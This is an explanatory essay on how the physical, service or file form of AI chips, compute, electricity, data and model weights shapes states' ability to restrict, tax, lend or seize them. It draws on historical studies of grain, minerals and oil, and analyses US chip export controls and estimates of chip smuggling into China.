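# How the form of compute, data and energy shapes who can control and use them for AI

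## What does the form of a resource have to do with who can use it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) depends on specialised chips, the data centres that house them, electricity, training data, and finished models, which consist of learned numbers. Chips and data centres are physical objects, while electricity is a flow. Computing power that a developer rents from another company is a service, which the supplier can stop. Data and finished models are files, which anyone who holds them can copy for almost nothing.

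These differences in form affect who can use each resource. Whether a government wants to keep a rival from building advanced AI or give safety researchers the means to study it, it has to act on objects, flows, services and files, and a measure that works well on one may have no effect on another.

### What goes into a model

A modern AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. To train the model, the developer runs text, images or other data through it, compares the output with what the data contain, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. AI chips, which are processors that do many multiplications at once, carry out the arithmetic. Nvidia's H100 is the usual reference point. Training a leading model takes thousands of these chips connected by fast networks, usually close together in a data centre, an industrial building with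 its own cooling and a large power supply.

An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts by NVIDIA's specification, and the rest of the server uses additional power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses a figure of 10.2 kilowatts for a standard eight-chip server. At that rate, a cluster of 20,000 H100s needs over 25 megawatts, excluding networking, storage and cooling.

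When training ends, the developer saves the weights as a file. To run the model, somebody loads a copy onto chips and sends it requests, and every answer uses more computation and electricity. A single copy may need only a few dozen chips, but serving millions of customers takes far more. Amazon's cloud business estimated that running models, as opposed to training them, made up 90% of its workload.

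Compute is the computing power that chips supply, and its users often don't own the chips. For example, cloud partners own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Remote access, which means using chips over a network while they stay in someone else's data centre, makes rented compute a different resource from the chips themselves.

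### Seven properties

A resource is rival when one user's use prevents others from using it at the same time. A chip is rival because no one else can use it while it runs one company's training job. A resource is excludable when its holder can keep others from using it. The owner of a data centre, for example, can exclude a customer by cutting their network link.

A resource is storable if its holder can set it aside and use it later. Chips can be kept in a warehouse, though they go out of date, but an hour of chip time that nobody books is lost. A resource is movable if its holder can take it elsewhere and use it there, as with a crate of chips but not a data centre. A resource is copyable if duplicating it costs next to nothing and leaves the original intact, as with a file of model weights.

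The last two properties concern what outsiders can know. A resource is detectable if they can notice it without the holder's help, as they can spot a large data centre in a satellite image. It is quantifiable if everyone can agree on a number for how much of it there is, as they can with metered electricity.

Form does not determine all seven. Model weights are excludable while they are only on a developer's private servers, but not once the same file is on a public website. Excluding people from using a file depends on keeping it secret, so the developer loses that ability once the file leaks.

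### The case for governing compute

Sastry and colleagues were the first to argue in full that compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms (the methods and code of training) or human talent, the other inputs to AI. They argue that compute matters because using more of it has reliably produced more capable models. The amount used to train notable models grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years, doubling roughly every six months. They also argue that compute is governable because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because its supply chain is very concentrated.

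The argument by Sastry and colleagues that AI compute is detectable has grown stronger since 2024, when they wrote of AI clusters that drew up to dozens of megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that by late 2025 a single Amazon campus in Indiana that serves Anthropic had over 600 megawatts of capacity for its computing equipment. A site that large is hard to hide. But a satellite image of a building does not show what runs inside, and most data centres do plenty of work unrelated to AI. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that a determined builder might go underground, though they knew of no AI cluster that had.

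The form of a resource affects who can use it mainly through excludability, which is how easily its holder can keep others from using it. To use a chip, a person must either possess it or rent time on it from whoever does, and the possessor can always cut off access. Nobody has that control over ideas and data once they are public. Removing a paper from the website that hosted it doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded, which some researchers call the copy problem. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

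Measuring compute mostly means counting chips and reading their specifications. Talent is harder to measure, because a scientist's citation count is a poor guide to what she will do next.

A few companies dominate the supply chain for advanced AI chips. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines needed to make the most advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, such as the H100, when Sastry and colleagues wrote. Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, a sponsored chart and so a weaker source, puts Nvidia's share at about 65.5% of the AI computing capacity that five suppliers shipped in the last quarter of 2025, with Google a distant second. The two figures do not show that Nvidia's share fell, because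 the newer one also counts AI chips that are not graphics processors, such as Google's own.

In the paper's summary ratings, compute scores high on detectability, excludability, quantifiability and supply concentration. Data scores low on detectability and supply concentration but medium on excludability and quantifiability, so the ratings do not treat it as ungovernable. Trained models score medium on excludability and high on concentration, since only a few organisations can make a leading one. A government that wants to control the weights of leading models therefore has few organisations to deal with, at least until somebody publishes or steals the file.

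The argument shows that chips are easier to govern than files, but not that they are easy to govern. The best objection comes from its own proponents, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, who point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that better algorithms and hardware keep lowering the compute and money needed for any given capability. They also note that AlphaFold 2, which beat human experts at predicting how proteins fold, needed about a hundredth of the compute of models like GPT-4.

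How well control of compute works depends on what the controller is worried about. It remains an effective way to influence who has the best model in the world as long as more compute produces a better model, but it becomes less effective every year at keeping a fixed dangerous ability out of others' hands.

Heim and colleagues also mention that several of the full paper's nineteen co-authors work at OpenAI, and they call suspicion about this healthy. Another difficulty seems to me at least as serious for the state: when developers rent computing power, the company able to cut it off is a cloud provider, which may be in another country. Later sections test the argument on these points and on the chips that get past export controls.

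### Measuring compute

Counting chips is not enough to compare two holdings, because a new chip can do several times the work of an old one. US export rules therefore use a unit called total processing performance, or TPP. The definition in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a correction from the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, is:

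TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

The sum covers all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The 2 is there because the industry usually counts the multiplication and the addition separately, so "2 × MacTOPS" is in practice the speed on the manufacturer's datasheet. Bit length is the number of bits used to store each number. A chip can process more short numbers than long ones per second, and multiplying by bit length compensates for this.

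One trap remains. Datasheets like to quote speeds with "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a calculation, and the rule counts only speeds without it. NVIDIA (2024) notes on its H100 datasheet that the speeds without sparsity are half as high. For the SXM version of the chip, NVIDIA's product page lists 3,958 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives:

- 3,958 ÷ 2 = 1,979 trillion operations per second without sparsity
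- 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

The 16-bit figures give the same result (1,979 ÷ 2 × 16), and AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* gives about 15,800. The bureau's main threshold for a controlled chip is 4,800, so an H100 has more than three times the threshold TPP. TPP can also be added up across a group of chips to give aggregate TPP. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that a November 2026 rule on rented compute applies above 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, which 758 H100s exceed.

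Researchers mostly prefer to measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calculates these by dividing a chip's rated 8-bit speed by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second. Amazon's Trainium2 is rated at 1,299 trillion, so it counts as about two-thirds of an H100. By this measure, OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The world total at about that time was more than 15 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

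Both units measure only peak speed. Memory and the links between chips also affect what a cluster can do, so two holdings of chips with the same TPP may differ a good deal in practice.

The table compares the five resources. It has no separate row for data centres because, for these purposes, they are places where chips and electricity are used together.

| Resource | Copying, moving, storing | Visible to outsiders? | Meter | Narrowest point of supply |
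|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips (object) | No copying; easy to ship; keep for years but go out of date | Hardly, in a crate; yes, by the thousand in a data centre | Count, TPP, H100-equivalents | ASML for lithography machines, TSMC for manufacture, Nvidia for much of the design |
| Rented compute (service) | No copying; customers can reach it from abroad; unused hours vanish | Little, without the provider's records | Chip-hours | The cloud provider: outside China, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google |
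| Electricity (flow) | No copying; moves along wires; batteries hold a limited amount | Yes: power stations, lines, substations | Kilowatt-hours | The grid operator that grants a connection |
| Data (file) | Cheap to copy, move and store | Published data, yes; private collections, no | Bytes, or tokens (fragments of words) | None for public text; the holder for private data |
| Model weights (file) | Cheap to copy, move and store | No, unless published | File size, which is no guide to use | The developer, until publication or theft |

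### Four powers over a resource

Restricting a resource means deciding who may not have it or what they may not do with it. Taxing it means taking a payment when somebody buys, holds or uses it. Mobilising it means bringing it into use for a chosen purpose. Two ways to do this are lending it, which lets someone else use it for a time, and seizing it, which takes it from the holder without consent.

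A state often has some of the four powers without the others, so its control can't be described as a single amount.

In the mid-2020s, US rules barred Chinese companies from buying top AI chips but apparently let them rent the same chips by the hour from data centres outside China, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts. The rules restricted the chip as a physical object but not the computing service it provided. The Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that a provider of computing capacity ships nothing to the user and so falls outside the export rules. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes that advice in explaining how sharply the November 2026 rule departs from it.

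To tax a resource, a state needs a measurable amount and someone within its reach to pay. If its companies rent compute abroad, it can tax the invoices, much as many states already tax imported digital services, even if there are no chips on its territory to seize. Published weights are nearly the opposite case, because police can seize a server that holds a copy, but nobody measures the use when a stranger runs another copy at home.

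Governments can lend computing capacity they do not own by giving academics credits to spend with a commercial cloud provider. Sastry and colleagues say this is quicker than building a public facility but may strengthen the largest providers. The loan ends automatically when the credits run out. Nobody can lend a file in quite this way, because the borrower can return it and still keep a copy.

A state that seizes chips may be unable to use them, even though seizure looks like the strongest of the four. Suppose a host state (the country where a data centre stands) takes 20,000 H100s from a foreign owner and moves them somewhere safer. It now needs 25 megawatts of power at the new site, plus cooling, networking equipment and engineers who can make the cluster work. Without those, it gains almost no compute, though it has still denied the chips to their owner, which may be all it wanted.

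A provider of rented compute can end a customer's access in moments by disconnecting the chips. A court with jurisdiction can order the provider to resume service, or can seize the machines, but it cannot confiscate the service itself, because past chip-hours have already been used and future ones do not exist yet.

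## What do grain, minerals and oil show about form and power?

The idea that a resource's form affects who can control it is much older than AI. Economists have tested it on crops and minerals, and other scholars have used it to explain strikes and civil wars.

### Grain

In *The Origin of the State*, Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2022) argue that the rise of states depended on the appropriability of crops, meaning how easily someone else can take them. The usual account instead credits surplus food from farming, which fed rulers, soldiers and officials. Wheat, rice and maize are easy to take because they ripen in a short season and a farming family has to store the harvest to eat for the rest of the year. A tax collector therefore knows when to come and what to look for. Cassava, a starchy root, can stay in the ground until the family wants it and rots soon after they dig it up, so there is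 never much in one place to take, and it would spoil on the way to a distant capital.

On this account, rulers don't need an existing surplus. If they take part of the stored grain, the farming population shrinks, each remaining farmer has more land and produces more, and the rulers live on the difference. But where roots grow well, farmers who expect to lose their grain to taxes or bandits can plant roots instead. The theory therefore predicts that states depend on how much more cereals yield than roots, not on how fertile the land is.

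James Scott, a political scientist, makes a related argument in *Against the Grain* (2017). In a passage quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), he writes that only cereals are "visible, divisible, assessable, storable, transportable, and 'rationable'". Other crops have only some of these qualities. Scott puts more weight on measurement than Mayshar and colleagues do, since an official has to work out how much a farmer owes before collecting it.

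Scott's historical evidence leaves open whether grain led to states or states led to grain. According to Reason's *Statist Just-So Stories*, his earlier book *The Art of Not Being Governed* describes people in Southeast Asia who favoured root crops because they wanted to escape the state. If people choose crops for political reasons, finding grain and states in the same places doesn't show that the grain came first.

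Mayshar and colleagues avoid this problem by using climate, which no ruler could change. They took 1,248 pre-industrial societies from the *Ethnographic Atlas*, a database that places each society on a five-step scale from no authority above the village to a large state. From the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's estimates of potential yields, they calculated how many more calories per hectare the best cereal would give than the best root. Using two-stage least squares, they predicted from that difference which societies would grow cereals, then estimated how political organisation varied with the prediction.

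Growing cereals as the main crop moved a society up the scale of political hierarchy by more than one step, for example from a large chiefdom to a state. Land fertility had no significant effect.

Climate could still matter in other ways, such as through tropical disease, so the researchers also looked at the Columbian Exchange, when ships carried crops between the Americas and the rest of the world after 1492. Before then, maize was the only main cereal in the Americas, and yams were the only main root or tuber elsewhere. The exchange changed the advantage of cereals by different amounts in different places. Across 151 countries between 1000 and 1950, a one-standard-deviation increase in that advantage raised a 0-to-1 index of political hierarchy by 0.19. Fertility again had no significant effect.

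Most of this effect appears in the sixteenth century, which is awkward because Mayshar and colleagues note that Europe and Africa adopted American crops only in the seventeenth. Spain and Portugal were also conquering much of the Americas in the sixteenth century. Leaving out the periods when countries were colonies or protectorates cuts the estimate by about a third, though it stays statistically significant.

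Mayshar and colleagues concede the chief objection to their study, which is that their data do not identify why cereals led to states. A village with a shared granary may need a leader to build it and divide the contents, whether or not anyone wants to steal them. Grain that keeps and travels well also encourages trade, and traders want law and order. The researchers find heavier taxes in cereal-growing societies, but they have tax data for only 56 societies. The study is good evidence that cereals helped states form, but weaker evidence that this was because grain is easy to take.

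The case studies don't settle the matter either. When the sweet potato reached New Guinea in the seventeenth century, output and population grew greatly but no state followed, which fits the theory well. The case of the Bushong people of the Congo is less clear. They became a kingdom after taking up maize, while the Lele, their neighbours across the river, avoided cereals and stayed outside any such hierarchy. But a Bushong leader promoted maize, and the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson cite the same case as evidence that the political change came first.

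### Coltan and gold

The mechanism is easier to observe in eastern Congo, where armed groups have had to choose what to tax within living memory. *On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra, 2020) compares how they treated gold and coltan, an ore used in electronics. A coltan miner produces about 20 kilograms a day. Porters carry the ore to the village in bags of up to 75 kilograms, and planes take it out of the region. A gold miner finds 1 to 10 grams a day, little enough to hide by swallowing.

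Coltan and gold each had a price boom that began far from Congo. In 2000, Sony's announcement of the PlayStation 2 set off a rush for coltan, and the price rose from $90 to $590 per kilogram before collapsing at the end of the year. The price of gold rose sharply after 2006 as investors looked for a safe place to put their money.

Sánchez de la Sierra sent surveyors to reconstruct a yearly history of 239 villages and their 411 mining sites from 1995 on, using household interviews and the memories of village elders. He compared each place with itself over time. Armed groups could affect local mineral prices, so he used US prices instead.

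The table gives his main estimates, from the paper's 2018 version. Each is the change, in percentage points, in the probability of an outcome when the price was about 2.7 times as high (one unit on his logarithmic scale). "n.s." marks estimates that are not significant at the 5% level.

| What an armed group did | Coltan price rises | Gold price rises |
|---|---|---|
| Taxed output leaving the mine | +6 | −4 (n.s.) |
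| Charged a fee to work at the mine | +1 (n.s.) | +4 (n.s.) |
| Controlled the mine | +7 | +5 (n.s.) |
| Controlled the village | +4 (n.s.) | +12 |
| Taxed the village food market | −3 | +7 |
| Ran a tax administration in the village | −5 | +7 |

When coltan became valuable, armed groups put roadblocks outside the mines and taxed the bags. Miners could hide gold, so when it became valuable, armed groups moved into the villages where miners' families spent the money. There they taxed something else and set up the offices they needed to collect it, so hiding gold didn't free the miners from taxation.

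Transport mattered too. The coltan effect came mainly from mines near an airstrip, whereas distance from an airstrip made no difference for gold.

The evidence for a difference between coltan and gold is weaker on who controlled the mines. The estimate for gold, 5 points, is less precise than the estimate for coltan, 7 points, but not much smaller. The difference is clearer in what the groups taxed and in what they did in the villages.

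The main objection is that the two booms happened at different times and involved different armed groups. Militias and foreign-backed groups held the region during the coltan boom. By the gold boom, members of the Congolese army were running protection rackets there for their own benefit, and excluding them from the analysis weakens the finding that armed groups moved into gold villages. The findings on village taxes are more robust, and get stronger when Sánchez de la Sierra compares each armed organisation with itself. The evidence also relies on people's memories of events that were sometimes more than a decade old. He considers their recollections of local prices extremely unreliable, which is another reason he uses US prices.

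### Coal and oil

People can get power from a resource by taking it, but those who handle it on its way to the user can also get power by threatening to stop it. Timothy Mitchell studies this second kind of power in his work on coal and oil. *Carbon democracy* (Mitchell, 2009), an article that shares its title with his later book, connects the form of these fuels to the rise of mass democracy.

Industrial economies depended on coal, which took a great many people to dig and move. Most of it travelled along a few fixed routes. *Five theses on sabotage in the shadow of fossil capital* recounts Mitchell's view that the weak points were the railway lines between mines and factories. A strike at the mines or on the railways could stop much of the economy, and workers used that threat to win political demands. Smith-Nonini and Nonini (2014), in *Fueling the neoliberal turn*, call this a chokehold.

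Oil needs far fewer workers than coal. It flows through pipelines and crosses the sea in tankers, which can change course if there is trouble at one port. *McJihad* (Morris, 2017) retells Mitchell's account of Winston Churchill, who moved the British navy from coal to oil. After the strikes of 1911–12, Churchill wrote that the general strike policy was "a factor which must be dealt with".

Mitchell gives no estimate comparable to those for grain and coltan. Energy Humanities' *Forum on Carbon Democracy Part 4* describes his book as a new narrative of the twentieth century, and a narrative cannot easily separate the fuel's effect from those of the wars and the growth of trade unions in the same decades. The navy had other reasons to switch to oil, such as the greater speed of oil-fired ships. Mitchell's account is most persuasive as a description of who could interrupt the supply of each fuel,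 and much less persuasive as an explanation of democracy.

Interruptions to supply continued with oil. Mitchell's *A system of sabotage*, an extract from the book, describes the oil companies as the main organisers of limits on supply. The power to hold back fuel had passed from the people who moved it to the companies that owned it.

### Concentrated and diffuse resources in war

Location also affects how many people it takes to hold a resource by force. Le Billon (2001), in *The Political Ecology of War*, studies the armed groups of the 1990s, many of which turned to oil, timber or gems for money as Cold War sponsorship declined. He distinguishes concentrated resources from diffuse ones. A small, well-armed force can hold an oil field, but diamonds scattered along a riverbed are much harder to guard, and anyone with a shovel and a sieve can dig for them.

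Later statistical work only partly supports Le Billon's argument about patterns across conflicts. His later review, *Natural Resource Types and Conflict Termination Initiatives*, reports a study in which oil inside a conflict area was associated with more battle deaths, and oil elsewhere in the same country with fewer. Another study found that surface diamonds had some effect on ethnic conflicts, but research on timber found no significant relationship. The review also cites the political scientist Richard Snyder, who argues that political order depends heavily on who runs the extraction, and that joint ventures between the state and private firms do best. Countries with the same kind of diamond deposits may therefore have quite different politics.

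### Which mechanisms carry over

Of these mechanisms, concealment has the most direct evidence. The Congo study suggests that when people hide a good, the tax moves to whatever remains visible nearby. A government that can't see who holds a copied file might likewise look at the money its users earn, or at the chips they run it on. Chips are easier to hide in small numbers, so a few in a crate are more like gold, while thousands in a data centre are more like coltan.

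Stored goods are easier to take because a large amount is in one place at a known time. Electricity and rented compute can hardly be stored, so power over them belongs mostly to whoever can interrupt the supply, as it did with coal. The number of people needed to move a good also matters, because they can interrupt the supply by going on strike. Files can't be stopped this way because nobody has to carry them.

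Mayshar and colleagues also mention in their grain study that women in Malawi, especially single women, prefer to grow bitter, toxic varieties of cassava. These take far more work to make edible, so thieves leave them alone. A good that is useless without further effort has some protection from theft, even when it is easy to carry off. AI chips have the same protection because they are useless without a power supply and engineers.

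People can copy a file of model weights and use rented chips from a distance, but they can do neither with grain, minerals or oil. Copying also leaves the original in place, so a developer may not notice it the way a farmer notices a missing sack of grain. The studies of grain and minerals therefore offer little guidance on files, or on resources that one party possesses and another uses.

A resource's form also gives rulers little power without force or law behind it. *Is Government a Protection Racket?*, the Los Angeles Review of Books' review of Scott's book, describes how collecting taxes in grain required fortified towns, written records and various kinds of forced labour. Rulers who pressed farmers too hard drove them to desert or revolt.

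A follow-up study in Congo shows that armed groups' treatment of villages depends heavily on whether they expect to stay. *On the Ends of the State*, by Sánchez de la Sierra, Henn and colleagues, examines an international military operation that permanently ended armed groups' ability to tax certain villages. The groups had administered and protected the villages they taxed, but after the operation they came back and plundered them.

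## How well can states control AI chips as physical goods?

The United States has made the most ambitious attempt to control AI chips. Since October 2022 it has required licences for selling the most powerful chips to China and some other countries. Much like older rules on machine tools and missile parts, these rules apply when a chip changes hands or crosses a border, so they work only if somebody can tell where it is going.

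### How a US export control works

Before shipping an AI chip abroad, a company has to check four things:

1. How powerful the chip is. The main threshold is a TPP of 4,800. Some slower chips also need a licence if they have a high performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security adopted this measure in October 2023, in place of the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia had been selling China versions with slower links and nearly the same computing speed.
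2. Where the chip is going. The rules sort countries into groups, and group D:5 contains those under a US arms embargo, including China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates to the list.
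3. Who the buyer is. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needs a licence even for a data centre in another country.
4. What the buyer will do with it. An end-use control applies to a particular use, wherever the chip goes. The November 2026 rule created one for data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies.

If any of these checks shows that the sale needs a licence, the exporter applies to the bureau for one. The bureau almost always refuses applications under a "presumption of denial", but an exporter whose application is reviewed case by case has a real chance of getting a licence, usually with conditions.

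Nvidia designs its chips in California, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan, so a chip could reach a Chinese buyer without ever entering the United States. The foreign direct product rule covers this route by applying US export law to a foreign-made chip if it is the direct product of specified US software or technology, or if it came from a factory whose essential equipment is a product of US technology. Nearly every advanced chip meets at least one of these conditions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the version of the rule for AI chips still applies to every destination.

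### Why foreign chipmakers comply

US rules on what a Taiwanese factory can sell to a Chinese customer have force mainly because the factory depends on American suppliers. *How the US exerts controls over foreign chipmakers in China* (Liu, 2025) describes how heavily TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix rely on machines from the US companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. A chipmaker that defied US rules would risk losing these suppliers.

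Chipmakers still depend on their equipment suppliers after delivery, because the machines need constant adjustment, maintenance and updates, and a steady supply of parts. In 2025 the Commerce Department announced the end of an exemption that had let TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix send US equipment freely to their Chinese plants. The department said it would license what the plants needed to keep running, but not what they needed to expand or upgrade. SK Hynix made about 37% of its NAND memory chips and 35% of its DRAM in China, and Liu quotes an analyst who doubted that such plants could keep producing in the longer term.

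An AI processor also needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it to supply data fast enough, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron make the leading versions in volume. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) placed export controls on this memory and extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment.

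These controls are costly to use because they affect allies as well as China. Samsung and SK Hynix's plants in China supplied 15% of the world's NAND chips and 10% of its DRAM, so delays in granting licences could raise memory prices worldwide.

### What China may buy

For a while, the threshold determined what Nvidia sold in China. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay below it, and Chinese customers imported almost $18 billion worth before the US required a licence for the chip in April 2025. The US relaxed that requirement in July, but China then restricted imports of the H20.

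The policy on the much stronger H200 followed a similar course. The Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell it to approved Chinese customers, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms in January. The bureau reviews a sale to China case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth, or how fast it can read stored data, is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, which has the same computing speed as the H100 and faster memory, is within both limits. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so it still faces a presumption of denial.

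Several other conditions depend on chips being physical objects. Exports of a chip model to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States, and they may not delay any American order. An independent laboratory must test samples from each shipment in the United States. A chip made in Taiwan therefore has to pass through the United States on its way to China, which also lets the US government collect 25% of the sale.

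The chips' detour through US territory added to Chinese suspicions. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* says the Chinese government was reportedly worried that the chips had hidden vulnerabilities. By May 2026 the US had cleared about ten companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but Nvidia had delivered none, and buyers had reportedly pulled back after guidance from Beijing.

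In mid-July Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The first deliveries under Chinese import licences went to ByteDance and Tencent in August (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*), but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. That left the companies few places to put the chips, because the January rule still presumed that export licence applications for Chinese-owned sites in third countries would be denied.

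Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* reports licensing records that a US House committee released in November. Companies had asked to ship 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Commerce Department had approved 879,000. The figures cover Nvidia's H200 and AMD's equivalent chip. Nvidia said that it had since stopped shipping H200s to China. Before that, it made $2.4 billion in licensed sales to the country in one quarter, according to dpa-AFX's *U.S. Approves 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that is about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved.

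In December 2026 the most powerful chips were still off limits to China. The H200 was legal with a licence, but Nvidia was no longer shipping it. The November rule's summary lists no change to the H200 policy. For much of the year, China's reluctance to import the chip kept it out more effectively than the US rules did.

### How many chips get through anyway

AI chips are small and expensive, which makes them attractive to smugglers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's AI compute and roughly 3% of the world's.

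Smuggled chips have to leave the legal supply chain and then reach users in China, so Epoch AI estimated smuggling separately at each point. For the first estimate, it gathered allegations from indictments and investigative journalism and discounted them for exaggeration and for shipments that may never have arrived. It then scaled up the total to cover undetected cases, using a median guess that the public cases made up 25% of all smuggling.

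For the second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year. For 2024, it assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. It then added an amount for buyers who arrange their own imports. Dealers are easier to find than most smugglers because they have to advertise and Chinese law does not forbid them to sell these chips.

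For each estimate, Epoch AI drew thousands of random values from the plausible range of every input. It then averaged the results, giving more weight to the first method. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates alongside two others.

| Estimate | Period | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
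| Epoch AI, chips leaving the supply chain | To end of 2025 | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, chips on sale in China | To end of 2025 | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | To end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The agreement between these figures is weaker evidence than it looks because the estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, built its estimate on one from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and Epoch AI borrowed the CNAS model of dealers. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS called these data "patchy and likely unreliable".

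The combined range also looks more precise than it should. Averaging two uncertain estimates narrows the range, but the extra precision is justified only if their errors are independent, and Epoch AI's two methods use some of the same reports. The 25% detection rate is an informed guess that draws on comparisons with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two unproven cases make up nearly 90% of the H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list of allegations.

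In the larger case, US prosecutors charged several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, with diverting $2.5 billion of servers through a front company. The indictment states that servers worth $510 million reached China, and other passages suggest that at least half of the total did.

Customs records provide evidence about smuggling that does not come from informants or prosecutors. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At about $31,000 per chip, the average in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 chips. Such gaps can have innocent causes, including differences in how customs officials classify goods, and not every server contains a banned chip. Still, the gap supports the view that smuggling was large.

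The controls came nowhere near cutting off Chinese developers, who may have got a third of their compute from smuggled chips. But the controls did keep the quantity down, since the 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled were about as many as xAI, a single American developer, had at the time. Smugglers also charge more, sometimes double the manufacturer's price, and cannot offer normal support.

Scattered chips are less useful than the same number in one place. One dealer told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, far too few to train a leading model. The Supermicro allegations, however, involve enough servers to fill a very large data centre.

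Licensing decisions can matter more than smuggling. The 879,000 chips that the Commerce Department approved in six months had more computing power than all the chips smuggled up to the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimate.

### Megaspeed

The other large case in Epoch AI's list concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company founded in 2023 that runs data centres with Nvidia chips. Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* recounts a New York Times investigation into roughly $2 billion of the company's purchases. The newspaper alleged that Megaspeed had made the chips available to Chinese companies or re-exported them to China. Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had any ties to China. By October 2025, American and Singaporean authorities were both investigating the company, Chen reports in *Singapore's Megaspeed faces US and local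 probes over alleged Nvidia chip diversion*.

Of the two acts alleged, re-exporting controlled chips to China without a licence would break US rules, but letting Chinese customers use chips that stayed in Malaysia over a network was generally legal at the time.

The best evidence of missing chips comes from a later Bloomberg investigation, which Epoch AI quotes. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's count of Megaspeed's equipment came to the equivalent of about 86,000. About 50,000 are therefore unaccounted for, most of them probably from the newer Blackwell generation. Chips in storage or in transit could explain some of the gap, and the count doesn't show that any reached China. Epoch AI's simulations allow for the possibility that none did.

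The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays a report that US officials wanted to put Megaspeed under special export restrictions. These allegations and the existence of an investigation do not amount to a finding that the company smuggled anything.

Megaspeed's case also shows how hard it is to trace a chip after a lawful sale. Nvidia knew its customer and visited its sites, yet the numbers didn't match. Location-reporting devices might have resolved the discrepancy if the chips had carried them.

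### The chips that TSMC made for Huawei

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, obtained advanced silicon without smuggling finished Nvidia chips. In 2024 analysts took apart one of its Ascend processors and found a die, the piece of silicon that does the computing, made by TSMC, which US rules had barred from supplying Huawei since 2020. Other companies had apparently placed the orders on Huawei's behalf. Suspicion fell on Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which denied any business with Huawei.

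In 2025, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, cited government officials as saying that Huawei had obtained more than two million of these dies. If each die has very roughly a third of an H100's computing power, together they would equal over 600,000 H100s, before losses in assembly. This deception at a single factory may therefore have given China about as much computing power as all the smuggling in Epoch AI's median estimate.

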